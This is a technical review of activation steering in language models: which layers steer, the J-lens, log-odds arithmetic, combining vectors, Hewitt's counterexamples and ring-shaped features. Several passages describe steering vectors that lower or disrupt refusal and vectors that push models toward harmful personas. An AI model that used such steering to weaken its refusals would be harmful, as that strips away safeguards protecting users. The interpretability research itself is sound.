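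Subtracting the features that missed at 86 percent lowered the refusal rate substantially at a strength of 20, so they do affect refusal but needed more strength than the experiment allowed. They may have needed more partly because Khan and colleagues used the same strengths at every layer without adjusting for the length of the hidden states. If those states grow as each layer adds to the running sum, a strength of 5 is a smaller relative change at layer 36 than at layer 20. Each layer also has its own autoencoder, so the table compares different features. Refusals were counted with a keyword search that caught only 57.5 percent of them, so the strengths needed are probably lower than reported at every layer.

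Refusal became hard to steer in layers 22 to 24 of Gemma-2-2B, the same layers where Billa found it easiest to change a single word. The two experiments used different vectors and different versions of the model, but the contrast is what one would expect if the late layers mainly determine word choice.

### Do the layers share coordinates?

The residual stream carries each layer's additions forward unchanged, so a vector that means "France" at layer 15 is less likely to mean something else at layer 25. Differences in how layers represent concepts are therefore a less likely reason why only some layers support concept arithmetic. *RESAE* (Poduval, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) points out that sparse autoencoders trained separately on each layer can waste capacity describing the same carried-forward information repeatedly. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark's result also suggests that layers represent concepts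 similarly, because two neighbouring layers that can be swapped without ruining the predictions must use roughly the same coordinates.

The J-lens, however, exists because the coordinates are not quite the same. Its matrix for each layer corrects for a change that the logit lens ignores. One can write this matrix as

J = cI + A

where I is the identity matrix, which stands for the direct path along the residual stream, c is a constant, and A is the average effect of the attention heads and MLPs still to come. Near the end of the model few of them remain, A shrinks, and the two lenses agree. Further back, A is larger and turns the J-lens vectors away from the rows of the unembedding.

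*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026) reported a result that seems to suggest the opposite. Shone and Dunlap moved the outputs of individual neurons to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning in most of them. In the companion piece, they describe this as writing in an "approximately fixed basis". To illustrate a neuron's output, they give the example of a neuron in layer 28 of a Llama model that adds "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program.

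Both findings can be true. For example, the J-lens vector for "John" might be (1, 1) at one layer and (1, 0.2) at a later one, a turn of about 34 degrees. A neuron that writes (1, 0) has a dot product of 1 with both, so it promotes "John" equally at either layer, even though the best direction for promoting "John" has changed. The effect of a neuron that writes (0, 1) would fall from 1 to 0.2. Shone and Dunlap's result implies that most neurons are more like the first one.

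Neurons with fixed meanings could also produce the turning directions that Henry observed. If a neuron in layer 10 responds to negation by adding (1, 0), and another in layer 12 responds by adding (0, 1), the direction for negation turns 45 degrees, from (1, 0) to (1, 1), even though each neuron adds a fixed vector.

Centred kernel alignment, the measure that grouped Claude's layers into three blocks, cannot measure how far the coordinates move because, as Elie explains, rotating all of one layer's vectors together does not change the score. Even separately trained models score about 0.5 to 0.7 with each other at matching depths.

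Separately trained models are a useful comparison because no residual stream connects them, so nothing forces their coordinates to agree. Cheng and colleagues replaced one model's state for "Germany" with a rotated and scaled copy of another model's state for "France". They had calculated the rotation from fewer than 5,000 facts that both models recalled correctly. A median of 41 percent of these replacements produced the answer for the new subject, compared with 55 percent for a model's own states and at most 2.2 percent for random and shuffled rotations. Rotation preserves all lengths and angles, and the scaling multiplies every length by the same number. The later layers therefore depend mostly on the pattern of relations among the states, provided the states are first rotated into the receiving model's coordinates.

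Within a single model, a vector taken from one middle layer often works at another, but calculating a new one for each layer is safer. Mismatched coordinates can't be the main reason adding vectors fails in the early layers, because Billa's vectors had no effect there even though each was calculated from the layer where it was added and so had the right coordinates.

### Are the early layers empty, or is the lens blind?

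Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that much of their evidence for a workspace starting at 38 percent comes from the J-lens, which may fail to detect concepts in the early layers.

The J-lens might fail in early layers because it averages over many texts. The earlier the layer, the more attention and MLPs lie between it and the output, and their effects depend on the text. Suppose that increasing one entry of an early hidden state raises the score of "spider" by 3 in half of all texts and lowers it by 3 in the other half. The average effect is zero, so the lens shows no effect even though the entry changes the score in every text.

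Kola Ayonrinde and Jack Lindsey later found roughly this kind of fault in the J-lens. They reported in an October 2026 Anthropic update that some token positions contribute very noisy values, which corrupt the average. Their improved version, the J++ lens, sorts the hidden states into clusters, calculates a separate matrix for each cluster and combines the matrices using learned weights, which mostly discard the bad clusters. It also changes how effects are traced backwards through the model, using a method from the R-lens, a variant designed to make early layers more readable. The J++ lens reveals intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens. Some content therefore seemed missing because of a weakness in the J-lens, though the update doesn't give a new starting depth for the workspace.

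The MLP gain can't show whether the J-lens works in the early layers. If the lens vectors there were mostly noise, the MLPs would respond to them as they do to random vectors, and the gain would be 1. We would also expect a gain of 1 if the lens worked but the early MLPs had no special sensitivity to concepts.

The blending test is better evidence, because an artefact of the lens could not make the position p change abruptly at 38 percent depth. The lens can also read some countries before this point. In the same experiment, it showed the names of unmixed countries within a few layers of the start, and only the ambiguous ones did not appear until 38 percent.

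But the test covers only countries that the prompt names with a single token, at the position of that token. It doesn't show when an unspoken concept such as the spider first appears. Blended embeddings are also unlike anything in the model's training, so the snap may partly reflect how the layers correct an unfamiliar input. Early hidden states clearly do represent which country the prompt named, but when given a blend, they follow it smoothly and have not yet settled on one country.

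There is better evidence that early steering fails than there is for why it fails, since Billa observed the failure with vectors made without the J-lens. Testing whether usable concepts exist earlier would require exchanging an unspoken concept in the first third of a model, using vectors from the R-lens or the J++ lens, and checking whether the number of legs in the model's answer changes.

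## Does scaling a vector scale the concept, and does summing two combine them?

If Olah's two rules held exactly, doubling a vector's length would double the amount of the concept, and adding two vectors would produce text with both concepts. Researchers can calculate what an added vector does at the end of a model, but they need experiments to find out what it does in earlier layers.

### What the output layer does with an added vector

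The unembedding scores a token as h · u, where h is the final hidden state and u is the token's row, and the softmax function makes its probability proportional to e raised to that score. For two tokens, 1 and 0, the ratio of the probabilities is therefore

P(1) / P(0) = e^(h · (u₁ − u₀))

The logarithm of this ratio is called the log-odds, and it equals h · (u₁ − u₀). Adding αv to h changes it by

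α (u₁ − u₀) · v

The change in log-odds is proportional to the strength α, and adding two vectors adds their changes. Probabilities don't change proportionally. For example, if a model can answer only "yes" or "no", starts with a 10 percent probability of "yes", and gains 2.2 in log-odds for each unit of v, then the first three units raise that probability to about 50, 90 and 99 percent.

| Units of v added | Log-odds of "yes" | Probability of "yes" |
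|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.2 | 10% |
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 2.2 | 90% |
| 3 | 4.4 | 99% |

The first unit adds 40 percentage points and the third adds 9, although all three have the same effect on the log-odds. Likewise, if their effects on the log-odds add, two vectors that each raise a probability from 50 to 90 percent alone will raise it to 99 percent together. A shrinking effect on probabilities is therefore not evidence against linearity.

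The dot product in the formula differs between concepts, so the same strength has a larger effect for some concepts than for others. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes this problem in the output scores of a model with a built-in vector for each concept. Its designers let the strength adapt to each concept. The natural length of a steering vector also barely predicts how well it steers. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared 50 behaviours and found that the distance between the positive and negative examples' activations explained only 0.2 percent of the variation in steering performance.

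The formula leaves out the normalisation just before the unembedding. Take the state h = (3, 4), where the first entry measures the concept and the second stands for everything else. This state has length 5, and suppose the model always rescales states to that length. Adding 5 units of the concept gives (8, 4), which the model rescales to about (4.5, 2.2). Adding 20 units gives (23, 4), rescaled to about (4.9, 0.9). However much one adds, the first entry can never exceed 5, while the second shrinks towards zero, so a large addition strengthens the concept only slightly more than a moderate one and erases most of the rest of the state.

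After normalisation, a concept's effect depends on the angle between the state and the concept's vector. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) found that seven language models represent concepts mainly in the angles of hidden states and much less in their lengths. This suggests reading "intensity as scaling" as a claim about how large a concept's vector is compared with the rest of the state.

At an earlier layer the formula also needs the Jacobian J of the remaining layers. For small α, the change in log-odds is about

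α (u₁ − u₀) · Jv

But J differs from text to text, and it changes as α grows. For example, a neuron might output only the amount by which some quantity exceeds 2. If the quantity starts at 1, adding 1 leaves the output at 0, adding 3 raises it to 2, and adding 6 raises it to 5. Thousands of neurons with different thresholds may still produce a smooth response on average, but nothing guarantees it.

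### An inner product that separates concepts

An added vector can also affect word pairs unrelated to its concept. In 2023, Park and colleagues worked out which vectors avoid this at the output. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Nguyen and Leng, 2025) restates Park and colleagues' theory before criticising it.

The theory covers concepts with two values, such as male or female and English or French. Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values makes sense. Gender and language qualify, because English and French have the words "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". Suppose these words have the following rows in the unembedding:

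- king = (0, 0)
- queen = (1, 0)
- roi = (1, 1)
- reine = (2, 1)

The step from male to female is (1, 0) in both languages, and the step from English to French is (1, 1) for both genders. Adding (1, 0) to the hidden state moves the model towards French as well as towards female words, because it raises the scores of both "queen" and "roi" by 1. Adding (1, −1) changes only the gender, since it raises the scores of "queen" and "reine" by 1 and leaves those of "king" and "roi" unchanged.

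To find such vectors in general, Park and colleagues replaced the dot product with what they call a causal inner product, which treats the steps for separable concepts as orthogonal. Their concrete example is

⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Cov(u)⁻¹ b

where Cov(u) is the covariance matrix of the unembedding rows over the whole vocabulary. The vector to add is then Cov(u)⁻¹ times the step between the words. For the four words above,

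Cov(u) = ( 0.5  0.25 )
     ( 0.25 0.25 )

Multiplying (1, 0) by the inverse of this matrix gives (4, −4), which points in the same direction as (1, −1). Under the new inner product, the steps for gender and language are also orthogonal, although the ordinary angle between them is 45 degrees.

The answer is exact because the four words combine gender and language evenly. Real vocabularies are much less balanced, so the covariance matrix gives only an approximation for them. Ostermann and colleagues note that Park and colleagues still found linear representations for a wide range of concepts in Llama 2.

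Nguyen and Leng object that the theory needs pairs of single tokens. No single token makes "The earth is flat" untrue, so truthfulness has no such pair. The pairs can also be ambiguous. For example, "king" and "queen" differ in gender, but also in first letter and in rank in a deck of cards. Nguyen and Leng instead use pairs of contrasting prompts, scale the difference between each pair of hidden states to the same length, and add up the results.

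*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) points out that a model has more independent concepts than dimensions, so no inner product can make them all orthogonal. The causal inner product can therefore separate some concepts from each other perfectly, but not all of them at once.

Park and colleagues later extended their theory to hierarchies, where the step from "animal" to "mammal" is orthogonal to the vector for "animal". Adding the step makes a word more mammalian without making it more or less of an animal. If "animal" is (3, 0) and the step is (0, 4), then "mammal" is (3, 4), with length 5, so more general concepts should have shorter vectors. Gangloff's test of mathematical concepts could succeed only if this asymmetry appeared, and it did not. However, Gangloff averaged hidden states over texts, while Park and colleagues worked with the unembedding,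 so both results can be right. Orthogonality is itself weak evidence of a hierarchy, since even unrelated directions are nearly orthogonal in a space with thousands of dimensions.

### How behaviour responds to strength

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested whether the log-odds also rise in proportion to the steering strength when the vector is added at an earlier layer. Their steering vectors were differences of means for five personas: a psychopath, a Machiavellian, a narcissist, a moral nihilist and someone who believes life has no meaning. For each persona, they asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it would say various things and measured the probability of the answer that fitted the persona. They varied the steering strength and the number of example answers in the prompt (up to 128).

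Their explanation uses Bayes' rule. The log-odds of a persona are its prior log-odds plus the evidence from the examples. Steering shifts the prior by an amount proportional to the strength α, while N examples add evidence that grows more slowly than N:

log-odds = b + aα + cN^β

Here a, b, c and β are constants fitted to the data, and β is less than 1. For example, with b = −4.4, a = 2.2, c = 1.1 and β = 0.5, an unsteered model needs 16 examples to reach a probability of 50 percent. One unit of steering reduces this to 4 examples, because −4.4 + 2.2 + 1.1 × 2 = 0.

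To test the formula, Bigelow and colleagues fitted it to the results at some strengths and used it to predict the results at the others. The correlation between predicted and measured probabilities averaged 0.98 across the five personas. As in the table of yes-or-no answers, the probability changes slowly at first, quickly around 50 percent, then slowly again. A slight increase in strength can therefore change behaviour suddenly, even though the log-odds rise steadily. The formula also predicts how many examples of harmful answers it takes to make a steered model follow them.

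This is good evidence that scaling a vector scales the intensity of the concept, but the setting was favourable. The model only had to choose between two words, which is the case the log-odds formula describes, and the coherence of its text didn't matter.

When models write freely, steering them too strongly spoils the output. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) sorted steered answers by whether the steering was too weak, successful or too strong. For every model and steering method tested, the share of successes first rose with the strength and then fell. Steering a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with probe vectors took less than a twentieth of the strength required for the other two models.

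The decline at high strength fits the normalisation example, in which a large addition crowds out everything else. It is also consistent with Gangloff's findings that steering towards mathematical concepts worked only in a narrow range of strengths, and that strongly subtracting a concept raised the measured amounts of all the concepts. Doubling a vector can thus double its effect on the log-odds within a limited range, which researchers have to find separately for each model and kind of vector.

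### Adding several vectors

In an early test of summing, van der Weij and colleagues (2024) found that merging the vectors for several behaviours into one mostly failed, while adding each vector at a different place in the model was more promising. Hewitt cites this study and one by Hong and colleagues (2026) as signs that reliably steering for several concepts is hard, although both studies offer ways to improve it.

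Part of the difficulty in summing vectors is geometric. The sum of nine orthogonal vectors of length 1 has length 3, so a strength that is safe for one vector may be far too high for nine. Dividing the sum by nine gives the average, which has length ⅓ and contains only a ninth of each vector. According to *SYNC* (2026), a study of steering for several personas, large changes to the hidden state limit how many vectors researchers can safely sum. The method BILLY therefore uses averages to combine several creative perspectives. But *SYNC* also notes that BiPO, which trains its vectors on preferred and rejected answers, could combine several behaviours in a sum and improve the scores for individual ones.

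The effect of a sum also depends on how much the vectors overlap. If two vectors of length 1 have a cosine of 0.5, their sum has a dot product of 1.5 with each of them, so the model gets more of both concepts than the experimenter intended. With a cosine of −0.5, the dot product is only 0.5 because the vectors partly cancel. *ORBIT* (2026) reports that the vectors for different personality traits have quite different lengths, and that the longest one at an early layer may not be the longest at a later layer. The trait that dominates a plain sum may therefore depend on the layer.

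Scaling the vectors to equal length only partly solves this. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) combined pairs of trait vectors in two models using several methods. Every method weakened the traits by at least 15 percent compared with steering for one at a time. Many answers were somewhat incoherent, and often one trait dominated the other. Vectors of equal length gave much more coherent answers, and adding both at layer 20 was the only method that kept the answers coherent in both models while weakening the traits only moderately. Even then, one trait was stronger than the other.

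This seems to contradict van der Weij and colleagues, who had better results when they spread the vectors over the model. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) gives one possible reason why spreading them can cause trouble. Researchers compute each vector from the hidden states of an unsteered model. If they add an extraversion vector at layer 10, the states that reach layer 15 no longer resemble those they used to compute, say, the agreeableness vector. That vector may then no longer point towards its trait. Adding both vectors at one layer avoids this problem but makes a larger change at that layer. The better arrangement probably depends on the vectors and their strengths.

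Combining a behaviour with a language is also difficult. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* compares three methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with nine target languages. Plain contrastive vectors scored 45.4 on average, prompting for both the behaviour and the language scored 63.2, and steering with a strength that depended on the hidden state scored 73.3. Plain vectors did much better in English (68.4) than in Japanese (21.7). In English they beat prompting, which scored 50.1, so their low average comes from the other languages.

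Some comparisons may make sums look worse than they are. *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026) uses summed vectors as a baseline for another method and multiplies every vector by 3.0, a value chosen for its performance on single behaviours. The sum of two orthogonal vectors of equal length is about 41 percent longer than either vector, which may be past the best strength. A fairer test would tune the strength of the sum separately.

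Some failures also have causes other than vector arithmetic. Fritz (2026) reports in *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* that models often control a concept less well when the prompt asks for two concepts at once, even if the two should be independent. A text that is both funny and persuasive may be harder to write than one that only has to be funny or persuasive. Lower scores after adding two vectors are therefore evidence against additivity only if the drop is larger than the one from prompting for both concepts.

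### Where sums and differences do work

The best case for adding and subtracting comes from *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026), which found that different vectors control how much risk a model takes in a task and how much risk it reports taking in a questionnaire. Vectors built from personality descriptions changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests but never changed the behaviour more than random vectors did. Vectors built from the model's own choices in the task changed the behaviour in all 16 tests and hardly affected the questionnaire answers.

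They then added one vector of each kind, choosing the signs so that reported and actual risk should move in the same direction. This succeeded in 91 percent of cases. When they subtracted the questionnaire vector instead, the two moved in opposite directions in 77.4 percent of cases, compared with 8.5 percent before. The result held in all four models. Moving the two in opposite directions worked less often when the behaviour vector also moved the questionnaire answers in the same direction as the behaviour, as one would expect if the effects add up. The success rates only count whether each measure moved in the right direction, not whether it moved by the right amount.

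The two groups of vectors were nearly orthogonal, which may have helped, but orthogonality isn't enough to keep their effects separate. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) studied vectors for autonomy, tool use, persistence, risk calibration and deference in a 35-billion-parameter model. No two had a cosine similarity above 0.086, yet steering for one trait also changed others. Different changes to the hidden state apparently led to similar behaviour, perhaps because later layers combine them into a more general tendency to act independently.

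Whether the effects of two vectors add up is a separate question from whether each vector affects only one concept. Suppose vector A raises politeness by 2 and formality by 1, while vector B raises only formality, by 2. If adding both raises politeness by 2 and formality by 3, the effects add perfectly, even though A affects both concepts. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2026) tested steering with features from several interpretability methods and found that changing one feature often affected many concepts, but pairs of features hardly interacted. When effects add in this way, a researcher could measure what each vector does alone and then choose how much of each to add to get the desired mixture.

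Another option is to measure the concepts while the model runs and correct the amounts. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) uses feedback to steer towards a separate target for each of two concepts. In one test, a Llama model was steered to include football and church in stories that began with "Once upon a time". Raising the shared strength setting from 0.5 to 2.5 increased the measured prevalence of football from 0.14 to 0.90 and of church from 0.02 to 0.62. However, the same setting could give very different amounts of each concept, such as 0.81 for football and 0.27 for church at a setting of 1.5.

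Weighted averages can also produce mixtures of tasks. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) studies transformers trained on a known set of tasks, where the experimenters can calculate the ideal prediction. They moved the hidden state to points between the vectors for different tasks and left everything orthogonal to those vectors unchanged. The model's predictions followed the weights closely throughout the range. A rule that always picked the most heavily weighted task predicted the output well only when one task clearly dominated.

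These weights add up to 1, so a 50–50 mixture represents uncertainty between two tasks rather than an instruction to do both. The result supports Olah's suggestion that a vector's length may represent confidence. It is less relevant to a text that should be both fully funny and fully persuasive.

*Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026) distinguishes such cases with logical operations. A conceptor is a matrix that preserves the directions in which a concept's hidden states vary and weakens the others. If C is the conceptor for a concept, then I − C, where I is the identity matrix, does the reverse and serves as NOT. OR preserves the directions of either concept, while AND preserves only those they share. The concepts in the study had low overlap, from 0.18 to 0.38, and at that level NOT and OR had little effect on unrelated concepts. AND was useful only for concepts with related themes,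 because unrelated concepts share few directions. OR is therefore the closest operation to adding two unrelated vectors, even though the desired text might be described as "funny and persuasive".

### One vector for four behaviours

Hewitt, a researcher at Columbia University, built counterexamples that challenge the rules of addition and scaling themselves. The failures described so far could still occur if those rules were basically right but hard to control. To build the counterexamples, Hewitt used gradient descent to train steering vectors on common language models, penalizing vectors that changed the model's output probabilities too much.

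One experiment produced a single direction v and four strengths, each of which made the model perform a different one of four tasks:

- α₁v steers for task 1
- α₂v steers for task 2
- α₃v steers for task 3
- α₄v steers for task 4

At each strength, the vector steered the model only toward the task for that strength. One task was to write with negative sentiment, for instance about a weekly visit to the corner shop. Hewitt avoided positive sentiment because the example texts were already a bit positive. A longer vector made the model do something different, whereas it would have made the text more negative if length represented intensity.

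Another experiment produced two vectors, v₁ and v₂, that each steered the model toward a different task. Steering with their sum, v₁ + v₂, made the model perform a third, unrelated task instead of the original two. This contradicts the rule that adding two features combines them.

A made-up example shows that a few neurons are enough to produce such effects. Let x be the amount of v in the hidden state. Neuron A has activation max(0, x − 1) and adds one unit of negative sentiment per unit of activation. Neuron B has activation max(0, x − 3) and, per unit of activation, adds one unit of formality and removes two units of negative sentiment.

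| x | Neuron A | Neuron B | Negative sentiment | Formality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The same direction thus produces negative sentiment at one strength and formality at another. Adding two vectors can also produce a different concept. If a neuron responds only to the part of x + y that exceeds 3, then two units of x or two units of y alone don't activate it, but both together do. The neuron could then write a third concept and cancel the first two. It is unknown whether Hewitt's vectors depend on such thresholds, but it is possible because a transformer's MLPs are non-linear.

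Some earlier networks also used a vector's length to distinguish meanings. Hewitt cites Csordás and colleagues, who in 2024 trained recurrent networks, an older design than transformers, to repeat sequences. The networks learned to represent positions at different lengths, like the layers of an onion. Hewitt wanted counterexamples closer to ordinary steering and to large language models.

### Are trained vectors natural?

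One objection is that Hewitt went looking for strange vectors. Gradient descent can adjust all of a vector's thousands of entries until the model does what the experimenter wants, and the result may be a hidden state that no ordinary text would produce. Olah's rules are about features that the model uses, so how it reacts to an artificial vector might not matter. A difference of means, by contrast, is computed from the hidden states of real texts.

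Hewitt sees no reason to call differences of means or sparse-autoencoder features more natural than trained vectors. The average of many states in a space with thousands of dimensions is an odd object, and nobody has settled what an elementary feature is. Hewitt also thinks trained vectors steer better, preserve the text's quality and have fewer side effects. Hewitt asks anyone who thinks naturalness matters to define it precisely and show that the definition excludes the counterexamples, but accepts that such a definition might exist and that an argument by Africa (2026) for the naturalness of differences of means has some merit.

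The claim that trained vectors steer better is true of some training methods. *Faithful Bi-Directional Model Steering* (Bao, 2026) gives AxBench scores for two of the methods Hewitt refers to, RePS and BiPO, which both train on preferences between answers.

| Gemma model and layer | RePS | BiPO | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters, layer 10 | 0.756 | 0.199 | 0.297 |
| 2 billion parameters, layer 20 | 0.606 | 0.173 | 0.178 |
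| 9 billion parameters, layer 20 | 0.892 | 0.217 | 0.322 |
| 9 billion parameters, layer 31 | 0.624 | 0.179 | 0.158 |

RePS beats the difference of means by a wide margin in all four cases, but BiPO does worse than the difference of means in three of them. Even a large advantage in steering would not show that a vector is natural, because a vector trained for its effect could work either by matching a feature of the model or by exploiting a quirk.

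Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that successful steering cannot settle this question, because many different vectors at one layer can have practically the same effect on a model's output. In their experiments on several models and traits, orthogonal changes to a steering vector left it nearly as effective. This weakens the case that any vector, including a difference of means, is natural if the only evidence is that it steers well.

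One could define naturalness by requiring the edited hidden state to resemble those that ordinary texts produce. Researchers could then check whether Hewitt's vectors produce such states at all four strengths. If only the weakest did, the counterexample would show that a model's response becomes strange outside its normal range, which the upside-down U had already suggested. If all four did, the counterexample would be much stronger evidence against the rule that scaling a vector scales the concept's intensity. Researchers could run the same check on v₁, v₂ and their sum.

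Differences of means behaved more regularly in the experiments of Bigelow and colleagues, where adding more of a vector strengthened the same persona. The model could answer only yes or no, so those experiments did not test whether the vectors also produced unrelated behaviours. Gangloff's averages, however, behaved erratically at high strengths without being trained to. Deriving a vector from real texts therefore does not guarantee that its effects stay proportional to its strength.

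The counterexamples contradict the assumption in Smith's "strong feature hypothesis" that every direction has a single meaning a person could identify, because Hewitt's v has at least four. They leave open whether all of a model's own features are directions, because they include no feature that lacks a direction. They are also compatible with the weak hypothesis, that some or many features are directions. Hewitt agrees that some directions may be truly linear, and objects only to relying on linearity in safety work.

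The weak hypothesis is enough for most steering. Under it, an experimenter who has tested a vector at strengths from 1 to 4 can use it at a strength of 3, provided the model, the layer and the kind of text stay the same. But they would need to test again before using the vector at a strength of 10 or adding it to another vector.

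## Why does the arithmetic fail for some concepts and prompts?

A vector that strengthens a behaviour on average can weaken it on many individual prompts. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), Tan, Chanin and colleagues steered a Llama and a Qwen chat model on 40 sets of two-choice questions. For each question, they measured how the gap between the two answers' scores changed as the vector's strength rose from −1.5 to 1.5. The effect varied widely within every set, and in several sets the vector had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the questions, which they call anti-steerable.

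Braun got a similar result on 36 sets of this kind. About a third of answers moved the wrong way, and the share ranged from 3 to 50 percent depending on the behaviour. Azizi and colleagues cite Tan and colleagues for a range of 30 to 50 percent, which fits the worst behaviours but is too high for the best ones.

The arithmetic can fail because the layer was badly chosen or because models can respond oddly to trained vectors, as Hewitt found. Some averages also lack the necessary information. Gangloff's, for example, did not capture which of two mathematical concepts includes the other. But steering also fails at well-chosen layers with vectors computed from real texts. The examples may have produced a poor vector, the concept's hidden states may lie on a curve, or the model may counteract the steering as it writes.

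### Examples that disagree

Both studies used contrastive activation addition. Each pair contained the same question twice, once with the answer that shows the behaviour and once with the other answer. Robertson and colleagues looked for layers where the difference vectors from such pairs point in similar directions, and this similarity also helps predict which behaviours can be steered.

Braun tested this on a Llama 2 model with 250 pairs per behaviour. Steering had a larger effect, and moved fewer questions the wrong way, when the individual differences pointed more closely towards their average. Disagreement also shortens the average, because differences that point in different directions partly cancel. The individual differences were about twice as long as their average for the most steerable behaviours and more than four times as long for the least steerable.

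If all the differences have the same length, their average cosine with the steering vector is 1 divided by this ratio. A ratio of 2 means a cosine of 0.5, or 60 degrees, and a ratio of 4 means 0.25, or about 76 degrees. So even a vector that steers well is at a large angle to most of the differences it was computed from.

More examples don't solve this, since about 150 pairs were already enough to give a stable vector for most behaviours. Braun also tried seven types of example prompt, some with instructions and some with worked examples. Different types could give very different vectors for the same behaviour, with cosines from 0.07 to 0.86, but no type was clearly best. Behaviours that were hard to steer with one type were usually hard to steer with the others. This suggests that the problem is often how the model represents the behaviour rather than how the examples are worded.

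Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, looked for the best way to predict failure from the examples alone. Their most successful measure was a signal-to-noise ratio,

SNR = ‖μ‖² / (variance of the positive states + variance of the negative states)

where μ is the difference of means and each variance is summed over all entries of the hidden state. For example, suppose that the states have a single entry, with an average of 1 for positive examples and −1 for negative ones. Then μ = 2. If both groups have a variance of 0.25, the ratio is 4/0.5 = 8. If both have a variance of 4, it is only 4/8 = 0.5, although the averages are just as far apart.

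Across 38 datasets and six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, this ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with the effect of steering. In the individual models, the correlation ranged from 0.69 to 0.82. *What Can We Actually Steer?* found that the distance between positive and negative examples explained almost nothing, which is consistent with this result because the distance alone ignores the variance. In the example, the distance is 2 in both cases.

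To find out why the ratio works, Bhattarai and Alhanai built artificial hidden states by adding a known concept vector to many unrelated ones. The ratio closely tracked how well the difference of means recovered the known vector, with a rank correlation of 0.91, but was almost unrelated to how much the vectors overlapped. A low ratio therefore probably means that the difference of means has missed the concept. The evidence from real models is only a correlation, however, and comes entirely from multiple-choice questions. The ratio is still a sensible check before steering because it takes little compute.

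### Vectors that carry something else

Even well-balanced examples can leave unwanted features in a vector. Tan and colleagues labelled the desired answer A in half of their examples and B in the other half, so that the labels would cancel out. Steering still worked better on questions about accepting correction when the desired answer was B, and on questions about self-awareness when it was A. In some datasets these biases explained much of the variation in steering's effect across questions, but in others they left most of it unexplained.

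One remedy is the filter that Xenos and colleagues used against unwanted topics. Azizi and colleagues propose another, which doesn't require knowing what the unwanted feature is. They used second derivatives to find, besides the flat directions, 15 "sharp" ones to which the model's behaviour is most sensitive. Later layers amplify the sharp directions strongly, but differently from text to text. Only 1 to 5 percent of a steering vector's squared length lies along them.

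When Azizi and colleagues steered with the sharp part alone, 53 to 100 percent of inputs came out wrong, depending on the model, behaviour and layer. They counted an input as wrong if the undesired word was more probable than the desired one, even if steering had narrowed the gap. The result is less striking given that random directions did about as badly, with 60 to 86 percent wrong in most conditions.

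Subtracting the sharp part and steering with the rest gives better evidence. This beat the original vector in all 25 free-writing tests. In a Mistral model, it raised the positive sentiment score from 0.67 to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1.

The most surprising case was a vector meant to make a Qwen model refuse harmful requests more often. Adding it at layer 10 lowered the refusal rate from 78 percent to 44 percent. Reversing the vector's sign also lowered the rate, to 68 percent, so the vector wasn't simply pointing the wrong way. Subtracting the sharp part raised the rate to 98 percent, so the vector contained a useful direction along with a small part that disrupted it.

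### Why a straight path leaves a ring

A vector can also fail because the concept's values don't lie along a straight line. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that the days of the week and the months of the year form rings in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They also showed that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such rings to count forward by days or months. A state's position along one dimension of a ring restricts its position along the other, so the two dimensions are not separate concepts. On a circle of radius 1, if the first coordinate is 0.6, the second must be 0.8 or −0.8.

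Suppose that the seven days are evenly spaced on such a circle, about 51.4 degrees apart. Monday is at (1, 0). Thursday is three steps further, at 154.3 degrees, which is (−0.90, 0.43). The point halfway along the straight line between them is

½ (1, 0) + ½ (−0.90, 0.43) = (0.05, 0.22)

The midpoint of the straight line between Monday and Thursday has a length of only 0.22, so it lies near the centre of the ring. The closest days, Tuesday and Wednesday, are 0.81 away, and the farthest, Saturday, is 1.22 away. A state there doesn't clearly represent any day. A state halfway between Monday and Thursday along the ring would have length 1 and be only 0.45 away from both Tuesday and Wednesday.

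The problem grows with the distance between the two days. The midpoint of Monday and Tuesday has a length of 0.90, so a straight path between neighbours stays close to the ring.

Because the days lie on a ring, a fixed offset between them doesn't work for every starting day. Adding Thursday − Monday to Tuesday should give Friday, but it gives (−1.28, 1.22), a point well outside the ring whose nearest day is Thursday.

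### Steering along the curve

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared straight paths with curved ones in Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the model questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, and averaged the hidden states at layer 28 over all questions with the same answer. Then they fitted a smooth curve through the seven averages. If s(u) is the point at position u on this curve, the two paths from h₀ to h₁ are

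straight: (1 − t) h₀ + t h₁

curved: s((1 − t) u₀ + t u₁)

where t runs from 0 to 1. With Monday at u = 0 and Thursday at u = 3, the curved path is at s(1.5) when it is halfway.

They replaced the model's hidden state with 50 points along each path, one at a time, and recorded the answers. On the curved path, the most probable answer changed from Monday to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. On the straight path, it jumped between days that are not neighbours, and near the middle an unrelated word was sometimes more probable than any day.

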